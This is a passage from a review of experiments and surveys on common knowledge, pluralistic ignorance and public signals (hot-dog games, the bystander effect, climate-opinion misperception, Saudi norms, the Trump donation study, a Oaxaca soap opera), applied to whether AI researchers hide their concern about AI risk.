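About half of the rise from 15% to 85% came without any publicity, when the baker learned only that the butcher knew the price. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to change behaviour by privately telling people what others know. A third level of knowledge added almost nothing. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data and offers a possible explanation, which is that people respond to the least certain link in the chain of beliefs. The second and third levels each contain one equally uncertain link, so people would treat them alike. This model fitted best of the four tested, but there were only four conditions to fit, and a rival model also did reasonably well.

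In *You better play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) had pairs play thirteen rounds of a game in which both did best if both picked the highest number, 7, and varied how widely players knew that everyone had been advised to pick it. Even the weakest form of shared knowledge helped players coordinate. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, under some conditions pairs coordinated successfully more often with two levels of mutual knowledge than with common knowledge. So publicity may add little once people have a good idea of what their partners have heard.

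Common knowledge can also affect experiments that were not designed to study it. *Best practices in replication* examines a failed attempt to repeat an experiment in which each group's earnings depended on its least hard-working member. Participants in the original heard the instructions read aloud together, but those in the replication read them silently on their own screens, so they had less reason to think that everyone had taken in the same rules. The paper argues that this seemingly minor change can account for the failure.

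### When one helper is enough

In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), Thomas, Pinker and colleagues asked more than 2,000 online participants to imagine renting market stalls in groups of two or five. According to Jarrett (2016), in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*, each merchant earned $1 a day, and on some days the market manager needed one of them to run an errand. The helper lost half of that day's earnings, but if nobody helped, everybody lost the full dollar.

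Willingness to help went up and down with each extra level of knowledge:

1. A merchant who alone knew about the errand usually helped, since she couldn't count on anybody else.
2. If she knew that the others knew, but they didn't know that she did, she tended to leave it to them. Each of them would feel responsible.
3. If they also knew that she knew, but didn't know that she knew about them, she helped again. They now had a reason to leave it to her.
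4. One more level let her off again.

When a loudspeaker announced the errand to everyone, people helped at a rate between these extremes. They helped less often in groups of five than in groups of two, which is the classic bystander effect. When knowledge was private, group size made little or no difference, Pinker reports in a book extract published in Behavioral Scientist.

The loudspeaker made people more willing to act in the hot-dog game because a partner who knew the price was more likely to join in. In the market, merchants had less reason to do the errand if another merchant who knew about it might do it instead. In the theory's terms, the game involves strategic complements and the market involves strategic substitutes. The experiments confirm that publicity can encourage action in the first kind of situation and discourage it in the second.

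With these stakes, a merchant is indifferent between helping and waiting if there is a 50% chance that nobody else will help. If everyone reasons alike, each member of a pair should help half the time, leaving a 25% chance that nobody does. In a group of five, each should help only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody helps rises to 42%. Real groups may do better. Campos-Mercade (2020) tested a version in which people could choose when to help. As the theory predicts, each bystander in a larger group was less likely to help and helped later. Contrary to the theory, the people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups. An announcement that everyone has noticed a fault could therefore make each employee less likely to report it, but a report more likely overall.

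Another experiment by Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker tested embarrassment, which Yudkowsky considers the main obstacle and which neither market game tested. They asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" for judges shown on a video feed, which was actually a recording. Some singers thought the judges didn't know that the singers could see them, while others thought the judges did know. Both groups were embarrassed, but the second was much more so, although both believed the judges could hear them. This supports the idea that people feel worse about an awkward moment when nobody can pretend it didn't happen. It doesn't show that a public signal can remove embarrassment, which is what a fire alarm would have to do.

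### Pinker's book and how people recognise publicity

Steven Pinker collected this research in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*. One of his examples, Joe Biden's televised debate in 2024, bears on the permission account's boldest prediction, that a public warning can move people without telling them anything new. According to a review of the book, *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'* (Maier, 2025), polls suggested that most voters already considered Biden mentally unfit before the debate, and the number didn't rise much afterwards. Pinker attributes Biden's withdrawal from the race four weeks later to everyone knowing that everyone else had watched.

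It is a good illustration but weak evidence. The politicians and donors who urged Biden to withdraw may have learned something new about his chances of winning, and polls of voters can't rule that out.

Reviewers mostly liked the psychology in Steven Pinker's book on common knowledge. Williams (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows by Steven Pinker review*, called the book lucid and measured. Marshall (2025), in New Scientist, found the chapters on psychology fascinating but complained that all of Pinker's examples of cancel culture came from the liberal left. Duncan (2025), in *The Naked Truth*, thought the material was well organised but found Pinker's asides distracting. Maier raised a more basic objection, that philosophers and psychologists don't agree on what common knowledge is, and that people seem to reach it far too easily to be working through endless levels of belief.

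De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, accept that the earlier games don't show that players thought about each other's beliefs. A public event might simply trigger an urge to coordinate, much as a full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm together. They partly answered this objection by asking people directly. Sixty participants read stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, and judged whether one character would be justified in holding beliefs about the other's beliefs to any depth. When both had watched the event together, 63% said yes. When only one knew that the other knew, 23% did. When 57 new participants saw cartoons instead of stories, 89.5% said yes for a public event and 17.5% said yes when the characters had watched from separate aisles, unaware of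 each other.

People seem to infer common knowledge directly from "we both saw it", and some do so when they shouldn't. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, ran three experiments with 802 participants and found that players had trouble telling common knowledge from several levels of shared knowledge, even where the difference could ruin their coordination. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake when designing the second study, and their co-author caught it.

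This means an alarm doesn't have to create perfect common knowledge to get people to act, which weakens Grace's objection that people sometimes stay seated when an alarm rings. But it also means some people may feel sure that a worry is already common knowledge, speak up, and find that their colleagues had no idea anyone shared it.

### Public and private signals

The difference between the messenger and the loudspeaker was extreme, because a player with private knowledge had no idea whether her partner knew anything. Experts who disagree about a danger have usually all seen some evidence, so their situation is closer to the global games described earlier. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested one of these games in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

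In groups of 15, participants chose between a safe payment and an attack on an imaginary currency, which could pay more but only if enough others attacked too. The reward for a successful attack varied from 10 to 90 units, and the safe payment was 20 or 50. When the reward was larger, fewer attackers were needed. In some sessions everyone saw the exact reward, while in others each person received a private estimate that was wrong by up to 10 units.

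Public information did not make behaviour erratic, even though theory allows many cutoffs for attacking when information is public and predicts only one when it is private. With either kind of information, almost everyone attacked above some cutoff and played safe below it. Groups with public information quickly settled on a shared cutoff and attacked somewhat more readily than groups with private information, but they still didn't reach the cutoff that would have earned them the most.

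Publicity therefore helped people act together, as the permission account predicts, but much less than in the hot-dog game. This is probably because each participant could also infer from a private estimate roughly what the others had seen. If most AI researchers have already read similar evidence about the danger, announcing that evidence publicly may also change less than the jump from 15% to 85% suggests.

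In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014), Cornand and Heinemann measured how much extra weight people give a public signal. Participants were paired, and each had to choose a number close to both an unknown true value and their partner's number. Each had a private clue, and the pair shared a public clue of equal accuracy. The experimenters varied how much of the payment depended on matching the partner.

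If matching counts for 75% of the payment, Morris and Shin's formula gives the public clue a weight of 0.80. Suppose instead that a participant assumes that her partner will simply average his two clues, and responds to that. The average of his clues already gives the public one a weight of 0.5, and she shifts further towards it because she can see the public clue but not his private one. This gives a weight of

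0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69.

When matching mattered, participants gave the public clue more weight than its accuracy deserved, but less than equilibrium theory predicts. Their choices were closer to the two-step calculation. Public signals therefore have an advantage over private ones, but probably a smaller one than the models imply. Misleading public warnings or reassurances should also do less damage than the models imply.

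### Cascades with balls and urns

Anderson and Holt tested information cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly chose one of two urns. One urn held two balls of one colour and one of another, and the second urn held the reverse. Six participants, who were paid for a correct guess, took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. A single ball indicated the right urn two times in three, so it was as reliable as the evidence that Ann, Ben and Cara had about the AI system.

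Cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Participants announced guesses that contradicted the evidence of their own ball, and a few unlucky early draws sometimes led everyone afterwards to guess the wrong urn. Participants had no reason to fear looking foolish, so people can follow a crowd against their own evidence even without that fear.

Later experiments suggest that people follow others less than they should. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Weizsäcker combined data from 13 cascade experiments, enough to work out which choice had paid best in each situation given the mistakes earlier players made. When people should have followed the others against their own information, they earned only 53% of what was available, compared with about 50% for guessing at random.

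Many real people in Cara's place would therefore trust their own evidence and say "dangerous", and the cascade would often break there. A person who does this does a little worse herself, but those who come later learn something from her answer. Because cascades often break this way, a purely rational cascade is a less likely explanation for long silences among experts. If people overrate their own evidence when they are anonymous and paid for being right, a researcher who drops her own view in a meeting is perhaps more likely to be protecting her reputation than deferring to her colleagues' judgement. The comparison is loose, because a ball from an urn is much easier to interpret than evidence about AI, and a researcher might reasonably trust her colleagues more on a hard question.

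### Enforcing a norm that nobody likes

In a wine-tasting experiment by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, reported in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), participants tasted several samples of the same wine, one of which contained vinegar. Before giving their own ratings, they saw that other tasters had praised the sample with vinegar, and many conformed. They then saw one taster dissent with an honest rating, and evaluated how well the other tasters had done.

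Those who had gone along criticised the dissenter when their evaluation was public, but not when it was private. The same pattern appeared when people evaluated a meaningless academic text that others had praised. In a third study, observers judged people who criticised dissenters to be more sincere believers. So someone who has conformed under pressure can seem more sincere by criticising a person who tells the truth.

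This is the closest of these experiments to what Yudkowsky describes. People hid what they thought because they had an audience, which gave the next person a false idea of the group's views. It also suggests that a scientist who publicly mocks a colleague's warning, or attacks a colleague for being too calm, may privately agree with that colleague. But the experimenters created the false consensus themselves, so the study shows how people could keep up a norm that most of them dislike, but not how often real groups end up with one.

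### How many people does it take to change a convention?

Centola, Becker and colleagues studied the opposite process in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired group members to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. After each group settled on one name, the researchers added a few people working for them who always used a different one.

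The old name survived in groups where these people made up less than about a quarter of the members, but where they reached about a quarter, the rest of the group switched. One name was as good as another, so people switched entirely because of what they expected others to say, not because they had learned anything about the face. Threshold models predict this kind of jump.

The critical share is not always a quarter, however. In the researchers' model, it rises if people remember more of their past encounters. The participants also had no attachment to either name, and the committed minority lost nothing when it failed to match. By contrast, a worried employee who speaks up for months without support bears the consequences herself, and some of her colleagues may sincerely disagree with her.

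In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gave participants a real stake in the outcome. Groups began with a norm that suited most members. The experimenters then gradually changed the payoffs until most members would have been better off under a different norm, but anyone who switched early was penalized for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96% of cases. Nobody has predicted revolutions nearly as well, partly because historians have to guess the payoffs and penalties, which the experimenters knew.

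Harmful norms often survived; even when participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity, the norms persisted because participants set it too high. Measures that gave people a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups switch. Those who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

The changing payoffs gave people a reason to switch but often weren't enough to make them do it, much as Kuran argued that private discontent isn't enough to start a revolution. A shared understanding of the payoffs made switching safer.

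*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated groups of AI agents and found norms that were even harder to change. Between 64% and 94% of agents told to privately oppose a policy didn't oppose it in public, and one open dissenter rarely won the group over. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulation assigned the agents their beliefs, instructed most of them to fit in, and measured conformity by counting keywords.

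### What small stakes, strangers and clear payoffs leave out

Most participants in these experiments risked only a few dollars. Thomas and his colleagues found that changing the payoffs within a narrow range made little difference. Someone who might lose a career may want much stronger assurance than a loudspeaker provides, but she also has more to gain from finding allies, so it is hard to guess whether higher stakes would strengthen or weaken the effect of publicity.

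Most participants were also strangers who would never meet again. Colleagues can work out what others think from years of conversation, so they may not need an announcement, but they will remember who raised a false alarm. Apart from the singing and wine-tasting studies, the experiments left out the fear of looking foolish. They mostly show that people hold back when they expect to act alone, which is sensible even in a group where nobody would laugh at them.

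The clear payoffs let experimenters separate the two accounts, but they also make the results harder to apply. In the hot-dog game, a baker who hears the price knows what hot dogs will earn if the butcher joins in. Someone who hears a warning about AI still has to decide whether it is true, and her colleagues' reactions are part of her evidence. The game shows that doubt about a partner can keep people from cooperating even when they have no doubt about the facts, but it can't show how much of the hesitation about a disputed danger comes from doubt about other people.

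## Surveys: how far people misjudge each other's opinions

It takes a survey to find out whether a real group has the kind of false consensus that experimenters can create. The usual method is to ask people for their own view and their estimate of the views of others in their group, then compare the answers. Suppose 70 of a laboratory's 100 researchers say they are worried about AI, but on average the researchers guess that only 40 are. The group has underestimated concern by 30 percentage points, and many of the worried researchers probably think they are in a minority.

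The comparison works only if people describe their own views honestly and if their guesses reflect something they really believe about their colleagues.

### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known study of this kind is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), which surveyed Princeton undergraduates. Liu, Shang and colleagues describe the study's design in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), for which they rebuilt three of the study's four parts to test whether AI agents answer as human participants do.

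In the first part, 132 students rated, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Any one student could be right about that, but a representative sample can't be, because the average of its members' own ratings is the average student's rating.

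The second part, with 242 students, added a question about friends and showed the same gap. Students presumably see their friends drink and hear them talk about it, so knowing people well doesn't seem enough to correct the error. We would expect this if the friends were also hiding their discomfort.

In the third part, which followed students over a semester, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, but women's did not. In the fourth part, 94 students gave their views on a campus ban on beer kegs. Those who felt out of step with their peers, although they were not, were less inclined to act on their views and felt more alienated from the university.

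### How common the errors are

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers from the previous 20 years, covering 434 beliefs about other people and more than a million observations. The topics ranged from neighbours' incomes to voters' political opinions. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, most respondents were right about only a fifth of the beliefs, and for more than 30% of the beliefs, over three quarters of respondents were wrong.

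If people's mistakes were random, about as many should overestimate as underestimate, but errors were balanced this way in only about one case in ten. In almost half the cases, more than 2.5 times as many people erred in one direction as in the other. In the United States, for example, more than eleven times as many people overestimated the share of immigrants as underestimated it. The review doesn't show that people generally underestimate agreement or concern, because its measure reflects only how lopsided the errors are, not their direction.

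People who hold a view also tend to give higher estimates of how many others hold it, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A group can show both this effect and pluralistic ignorance, though they sound like opposites. If 70% of researchers are worried, the worried ones might guess 45% and the calm ones 30%.

People's errors about their own groups were substantially smaller than their errors about other groups. Most of that evidence concerns American Democrats and Republicans, but it suggests that AI researchers might judge each other's opinions more accurately than, for example, the public's. The review may overstate how common errors are because, as Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge, researchers are probably more likely to publish a survey that finds one.

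### Concern about climate change

Climate change is probably the closest parallel to AI with good data, because it is a slow, disputed danger that most people say worries them. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 what percentage of the country was at least somewhat worried about climate change. Their average guess was 43%, but the true figure was about 66%. Supporters of four climate policies also outnumbered opponents by about two to one, while respondents believed nearly the reverse.

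The true figures came from Yale University surveys that the same polling company ran in the same year. Yale used identical policy descriptions but asked about worry over "global warming" instead of "climate change". A third poll used "climate change" and found 72% at least somewhat concerned, so the wording probably didn't create the gap.

The error was fairly even across the population. People with doctorates were off by 27 points and people who had never finished school by 28. Very liberal respondents were off by 22 points and very conservative ones by 33. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the whole country. This makes it doubtful that they had separate, considered beliefs about each policy and place. They may have answered every question from one general impression that Americans don't care much about the climate.

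*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but respondents thought only 43% of their compatriots would. According to Our World in Data, people underestimated this share in every country. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) puts the average gap at 28.7 percentage points when each country counts equally.

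A newer study found a milder error. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked 3,653 people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The average guess was too low in every country, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, where people guessed about 67% and the true figure was 88%. Geiger and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but the average guess in every country still put believers well above half. Underestimating the size of a majority should silence fewer people than believing that hardly anyone agrees with them.

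### Guessing towards the middle

All these climate surveys face the objection that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess towards the middle of the scale. They can do this without any social pressure. Someone who knows that her impression of how many people support a policy could easily be wrong might sensibly guess somewhere between that impression and 50%.

If everyone's impression is right on average and everyone moves halfway to 50%, then

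guess = ½ × true share + ½ × 50%.

Geiger and colleagues note that people generally underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones, whatever the subject. For example, they might guess 65% when the true figure is 80%, and 35% when it is 20%. A survey would then show people underestimating every majority and overestimating every minority, even if nobody had hidden a view or misread a colleague.

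The table applies this formula to the figures from Sparkman and colleagues and, in the last row, Andre and colleagues. The final column shows how much of each gap would disappear if everyone guessed 50%, which is the most that a pull towards the middle could explain.

| View | True share | Average guess | Guess after moving halfway to 50% | Share of gap explained by moving halfway | Share explained if all guessed 50% |
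|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% | 58% | 35% | 70% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 36.6% | 58.5% | 28% | 56% |
| Support wind and solar on public land | 80% | 43.4% | 65% | 41% | 82% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 39.5% | 58% | 30% | 60% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% | 58% | 28% | 57% |
| Would give 1% of income | 69% | 43% | 59.5% | 37% | 73% |

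(The published confidence interval for the renewable electricity gap is about 22 to 23 points, while the averages imply 26.5, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

A pull halfway towards 50% would therefore explain roughly a third of the climate gap. Even a pull all the way to 50% would leave 7 to 13 points unexplained, because the average guesses are below 50%. The American guesses clustered around 50% and around 25%. Those around 50% look like guesses from people who didn't know, but those around 25% look more like guesses from people who thought supporters were a small minority.

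Some of the more striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On each question, between 79% and 88% of Americans guessed too low. But a person picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random would guess too low about 66% of the time when the true figure is 66%, and about 80% of the time when it is 80%.

The objection also becomes stronger if people start from below 50%. If they start at 17% and move halfway to the true figure of 69%, they arrive at 43%, which is what people guessed worldwide. They might start that low because they assume that any group a pollster asks about is small, or because they think other people are selfish. In the second case, the low starting point is itself a pessimistic belief about others.

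The 11-country study shows how much the starting point for a guess can matter. Participants had to divide 100% among five answers: that climate change is mainly human-caused, that it is partly human-caused, that it isn't human-caused, that it isn't happening, and "don't know". Someone with no idea might give each answer 20%, which puts 40% on the two answers that accept human responsibility. The average guess in Brazil was only 43% of the way from the true share, 88%, to 40%, and in Indonesia only about a quarter of the way from 71% to 40%. People in nine countries overestimated how many of their compatriots thought climate change wasn't human-caused. The exceptions were Indonesia and Mexico, where the true shares, 18% and 14%, were the closest to 20%.

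So guessing could explain most of what that study found, but not all of it. Chinese respondents put the "mainly human-caused" group at about 40% when it was 23%, and a pull towards 20% would have made their estimate slightly too low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that culture plays a part. In a separate analysis of 55 countries, they found that people in countries with looser social norms underestimated others' willingness to pay by more, after allowing for how willing people actually were. The difference was about 3 points for each step on their scale, but the uncertainty range included zero.

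A better test would ask the same people about a view that half the population holds. If their errors come only from guessing towards 50%, they should make no error on that question, but pluralistic ignorance could still cause one. The American survey can't provide this test because the true figure was at least 66% on every question.

Bursztyn and Yang offer a rough test of whether guessing explains these errors. Across the beliefs in their review, people were no more accurate when the truth was near the middle of the scale, and where the truth lay had little to do with how lopsided the errors were. Paying people for accurate answers made no clear difference either. These results count against guessing as a general explanation, but the comparison mixes very different questions and populations, which could hide a moderate pull toward the middle.

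Surveys could also ask people how sure they are. Pluralistic ignorance, as Miller describes it, requires confident mistakes, so an unsure person who says 50% isn't an example of it. In the few studies in the review that asked, confident respondents were more often right, which suggests that at least some of the measured error comes from people who knew they were guessing.

### Do people overstate their own concern?

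The gap would also shrink if fewer people were concerned than say so in polls. For it to disappear in the 125-country survey, about 38% of those who said they would pay (26 of the 69 percentage points) would have to be insincere. In the American survey, about a third of those who said they were worried would have to be exaggerating.

Some exaggeration is likely. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used list experiments in Germany and the United States to look for it. In a list experiment, some respondents see several harmless statements and others see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive view, but the difference between the groups' averages shows how common it is. The results suggest that ordinary surveys miss some climate skeptics.

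The question about income is especially open to this doubt, because respondents could agree to a hypothetical payment without paying anything. They then estimated how many of 100 other respondents "are willing to contribute", and someone who answered 43 may have been predicting how many would really pay. If many of the 69% who said yes wouldn't pay, that estimate is more accurate than the poll result.

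Bursztyn and Yang point out that where a view carries a stigma, people may describe others' opinions more accurately than their own. They cite social distancing during the Covid pandemic as a case where this mattered, although other studies that checked for this bias found it wasn't a major problem. It could also have affected the Princeton results, if students told psychologists they were less comfortable with drinking than they really were. Misreporting can also make a misperception look smaller than it is, because people who think concern looks foolish may understate their worry even to a pollster.

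### Does the error change what people do?

Sparkman and colleagues suggest that the misperception may help explain why the United States had no major national climate policy despite solid public support. Their survey didn't measure whether the misperception led anyone to keep quiet or stay at home, and legislation can fail for many other reasons.

Whether misjudging others' opinions affects someone's willingness to speak up depends partly on their threshold, the share of people who must agree with them before they will speak. Suppose three people believe that 43% of their compatriots agree with them, when the true figure is 69%. The first has a threshold of 40%, so she speaks up already. The second has a threshold of 50%, so her mistake keeps her silent. The third has a threshold of 80% and would stay silent even if she knew the true figure. The average gap between perceived and actual agreement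 doesn't measure how many people are like the second.

The Princeton results show that people can share a misperception and respond to it differently, since men adjusted their attitudes to the imaginary norm and women didn't. The link with alienation is harder to interpret, because students who already felt alienated may have been quicker to assume that everyone else disagreed with them.

Misperception can also result from silence rather than cause it. People may avoid talking about the climate because the subject is depressing or starts arguments, and their friends may then conclude that they don't care. Correcting the friends' mistake would leave the reason for the silence in place. When Geiger and colleagues told people the true level of agreement in their country, they became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but no more willing to change how they lived or to support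 government action.

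## Field experiments: correcting beliefs about others and broadcasting in public

Corrections on other subjects have had much larger effects than the one Geiger and colleagues tried on climate change.

### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others in the room. On their phones, they anonymously answered whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others would agree. Eighty-seven percent agreed, but the average guess was 63%.

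A random half of the men then saw the true figures for their group. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who hadn't seen the figures, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Seeing the figures didn't raise sign-ups among men who had guessed too high, although the difference in response between the low and high guessers could be due to chance.

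The researchers phoned the men three to five months later and got usable answers from about three quarters of them. Among men who had seen the figures, 16% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Their wives were also more likely to have had an interview (6% compared with 1%). Employment outside the home was only slightly higher, at 9.4% compared with 7.4%, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

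The figures probably didn't work by changing the men's own opinions. The researchers didn't ask for those opinions again, but the effect on sign-ups was about the same when they counted only men who had approved of women working from the start. This supports the permission account's prediction that correcting second-order beliefs can change behaviour without changing first-order beliefs. Still, two thirds of the men who had underestimated support took the gift card after seeing the figures. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, so we can't assume that all these men still feared their neighbours' disapproval.

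The later results are harder to interpret. The husbands reported them, and may have known what the researchers hoped to hear. The job service could also have produced the extra applications without any lasting change in what the men believed about their neighbours.

A second experiment did not rely on self-reports alone. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of the women that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up for that job from 15% to about 26%, according to the company's records.

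*Misperceived Social Norms* also reports a national survey in which many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men were badly wrong about other men's views, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimate among male and female students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. Someone who learns that his neighbours would allow women to work may therefore still be unsure what they would think of a working mother.

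### What an election made sayable

An election also shows a whole country at once what other people think. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied how Donald Trump's success affected what people would say about immigrants. They recruited 1,600 people around Pittsburgh in 2018. Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

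The researchers then offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to a group that campaigns to reduce immigration. The donation cost the participants nothing, but the description included the founder's statement that European-American culture needed a European-American majority. The researchers promised half the participants anonymity and let the others think that people from their area might see their names next to their decisions.

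| What participants learned | Donated when promised anonymity | Donated when others might see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

News of a Trump victory raised public donations by 13 percentage points and closed the gap between public and private behaviour. It had no effect on private donations, so it doesn't seem to have made anyone more hostile to immigrants. Of these experiments, this is the clearest case of an event changing what people will express without changing what they privately want.

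The table alone can't show whether news about Trump removed a stigma or news about Clinton created one. An online experiment that the same researchers ran in the weeks around the 2016 election suggests that news about Trump removed a stigma. Before the election, participants were less willing to donate if they expected someone to see their decision. This difference disappeared when the researchers raised participants' estimates of Trump's popularity, and also after he won.

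Observers became more lenient too. The researchers asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and a participant who had made the donation. The Democrats gave significantly more to someone who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won. The researchers think this is because such a person might only have been trying to fit in. If so, a popular opinion is safer to express partly because expressing it is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes.

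An election result provides almost no evidence about whether immigration does harm, so participants had little reason to change their private views. A similar experiment on AI researchers might not separate the effect of permission to speak from the effect of new evidence as clearly, because a colleague's worry is also evidence of danger.

### Weak effects on climate action

Corrections about climate change have had mixed results. In an American experiment separate from their 125-country survey, Andre and colleagues told participants either how many Americans tried to fight global warming or how many thought people should. This led participants to give more to a climate charity from money they could have kept. The effects were strongest among those who doubted that global warming was real or dangerous.

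A much larger study, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), was less encouraging. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions, including one that corrected pluralistic ignorance, in 63 countries. Some slightly strengthened climate beliefs or support for climate policies. None got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several led them to do less.

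One possible reason is that a Saudi man's neighbours will notice if his wife goes out to work, while hardly anyone sees what a survey participant does for the climate. Fear of disapproval can't hold people back from an action that nobody else will know about. Many people may also think that their contribution is too small to matter, and learning that their compatriots agree with them doesn't change that.

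### When the neighbours know too

A woman who learns that most of her neighbours would approve of her speaking up may still worry that the neighbours don't know this about each other. They might criticise her because each thinks the others expect it.

Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, studied this problem among 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan. Interviewers gave each woman one of two real expert estimates, either that one in ten people wanted women to be more politically active or that seven in ten did. They also told half of each group that many of their neighbours had heard the same estimate. A few days later, the researchers recorded who came to a village meeting about a grant programme.

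The estimates alone made no clear difference to attendance. It was 1.3 percentage points lower among women who had heard the high estimate, well within the range of chance. Telling women that their neighbours had heard the same estimate shifted the difference between the high and low groups by 3 points in the expected direction, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.098).

Most of that shift came from discouragement. Women who heard that support was low were 3.6 points less likely to attend if they also heard that their neighbours knew. Hearing that the neighbours knew support was high had no significant effect. A published survey of a field's opinions could similarly discourage people from speaking up if it found that few people were worried.

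The experiment was probably a weak test of private correction, because the high and low estimates left women's beliefs about local support only about 4 percentage points apart. The Saudi figures had a more lasting effect on beliefs. Months later, men who had seen them thought 57% of their neighbours supported women working, while the other men thought 44% did.

Esenaliev and colleagues also point out that the Saudi men answered their questions at the same time in the same room. The men may have assumed that everyone was seeing the figures. If so, the experiment corrected each man's private beliefs and also led him to think the others had been informed, which may explain some of its success.

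### Chwe's rituals and the Super Bowl

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. Each subject of a new king may be willing to obey as long as the others do. At a coronation, the subjects see the king and see each other watching him. Chwe used this idea to explain features of ceremonies that look pointless if their purpose is only to inform. For example, a circle of people facing inward lets everyone see that the others are paying attention. An attentive listener learns nothing new about the message when it is repeated, but she becomes more confident that everyone else has heard it.

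A popular broadcast can also make viewers aware that many others are getting the same message. Apple introduced the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. A computer is more useful if many other people buy the same kind, so viewers needed to know about the Macintosh and to know that millions of others had just heard about it.

Chwe's evidence that makers of such "social" products pay extra for large audiences came from advertising on American network television in the late 1980s. The pattern fits his theory, but advertisers have other reasons to pay more for a popular programme. It reaches people who watch little else, and it reaches many people quickly, which matters for a new product. An expensive slot may also persuade viewers that a company is confident in what it sells. More importantly, the data cover what advertisers bought but not what viewers did afterwards.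 They suggest that companies believed publicity would help to sell computers and beer, but that belief may have been wrong. A proper test has to give some people a message in public and others the same message in private.

### A soap opera in a Mexican village

Eric Arias ran such a test in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. Working with UNESCO, he used a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it from the roof of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some houses.

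In the area the loudspeaker couldn't reach, Arias gave randomly chosen households the programme on a CD. Interviewers described it as an exclusive preview and hinted that nobody else had it. In the area with reception, he invited randomly chosen households to hear the broadcast together in a cafeteria. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people from 200 households.

The CD had no detectable effect. People whose households had received an invitation to the public event differed from the CD group in several ways:

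- They were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women.
- They were 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife.
- They were 16 points more likely to say they would teach their children that men and women share responsibility for housework.
- They were more likely to think that the community saw the violence as a serious problem, by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

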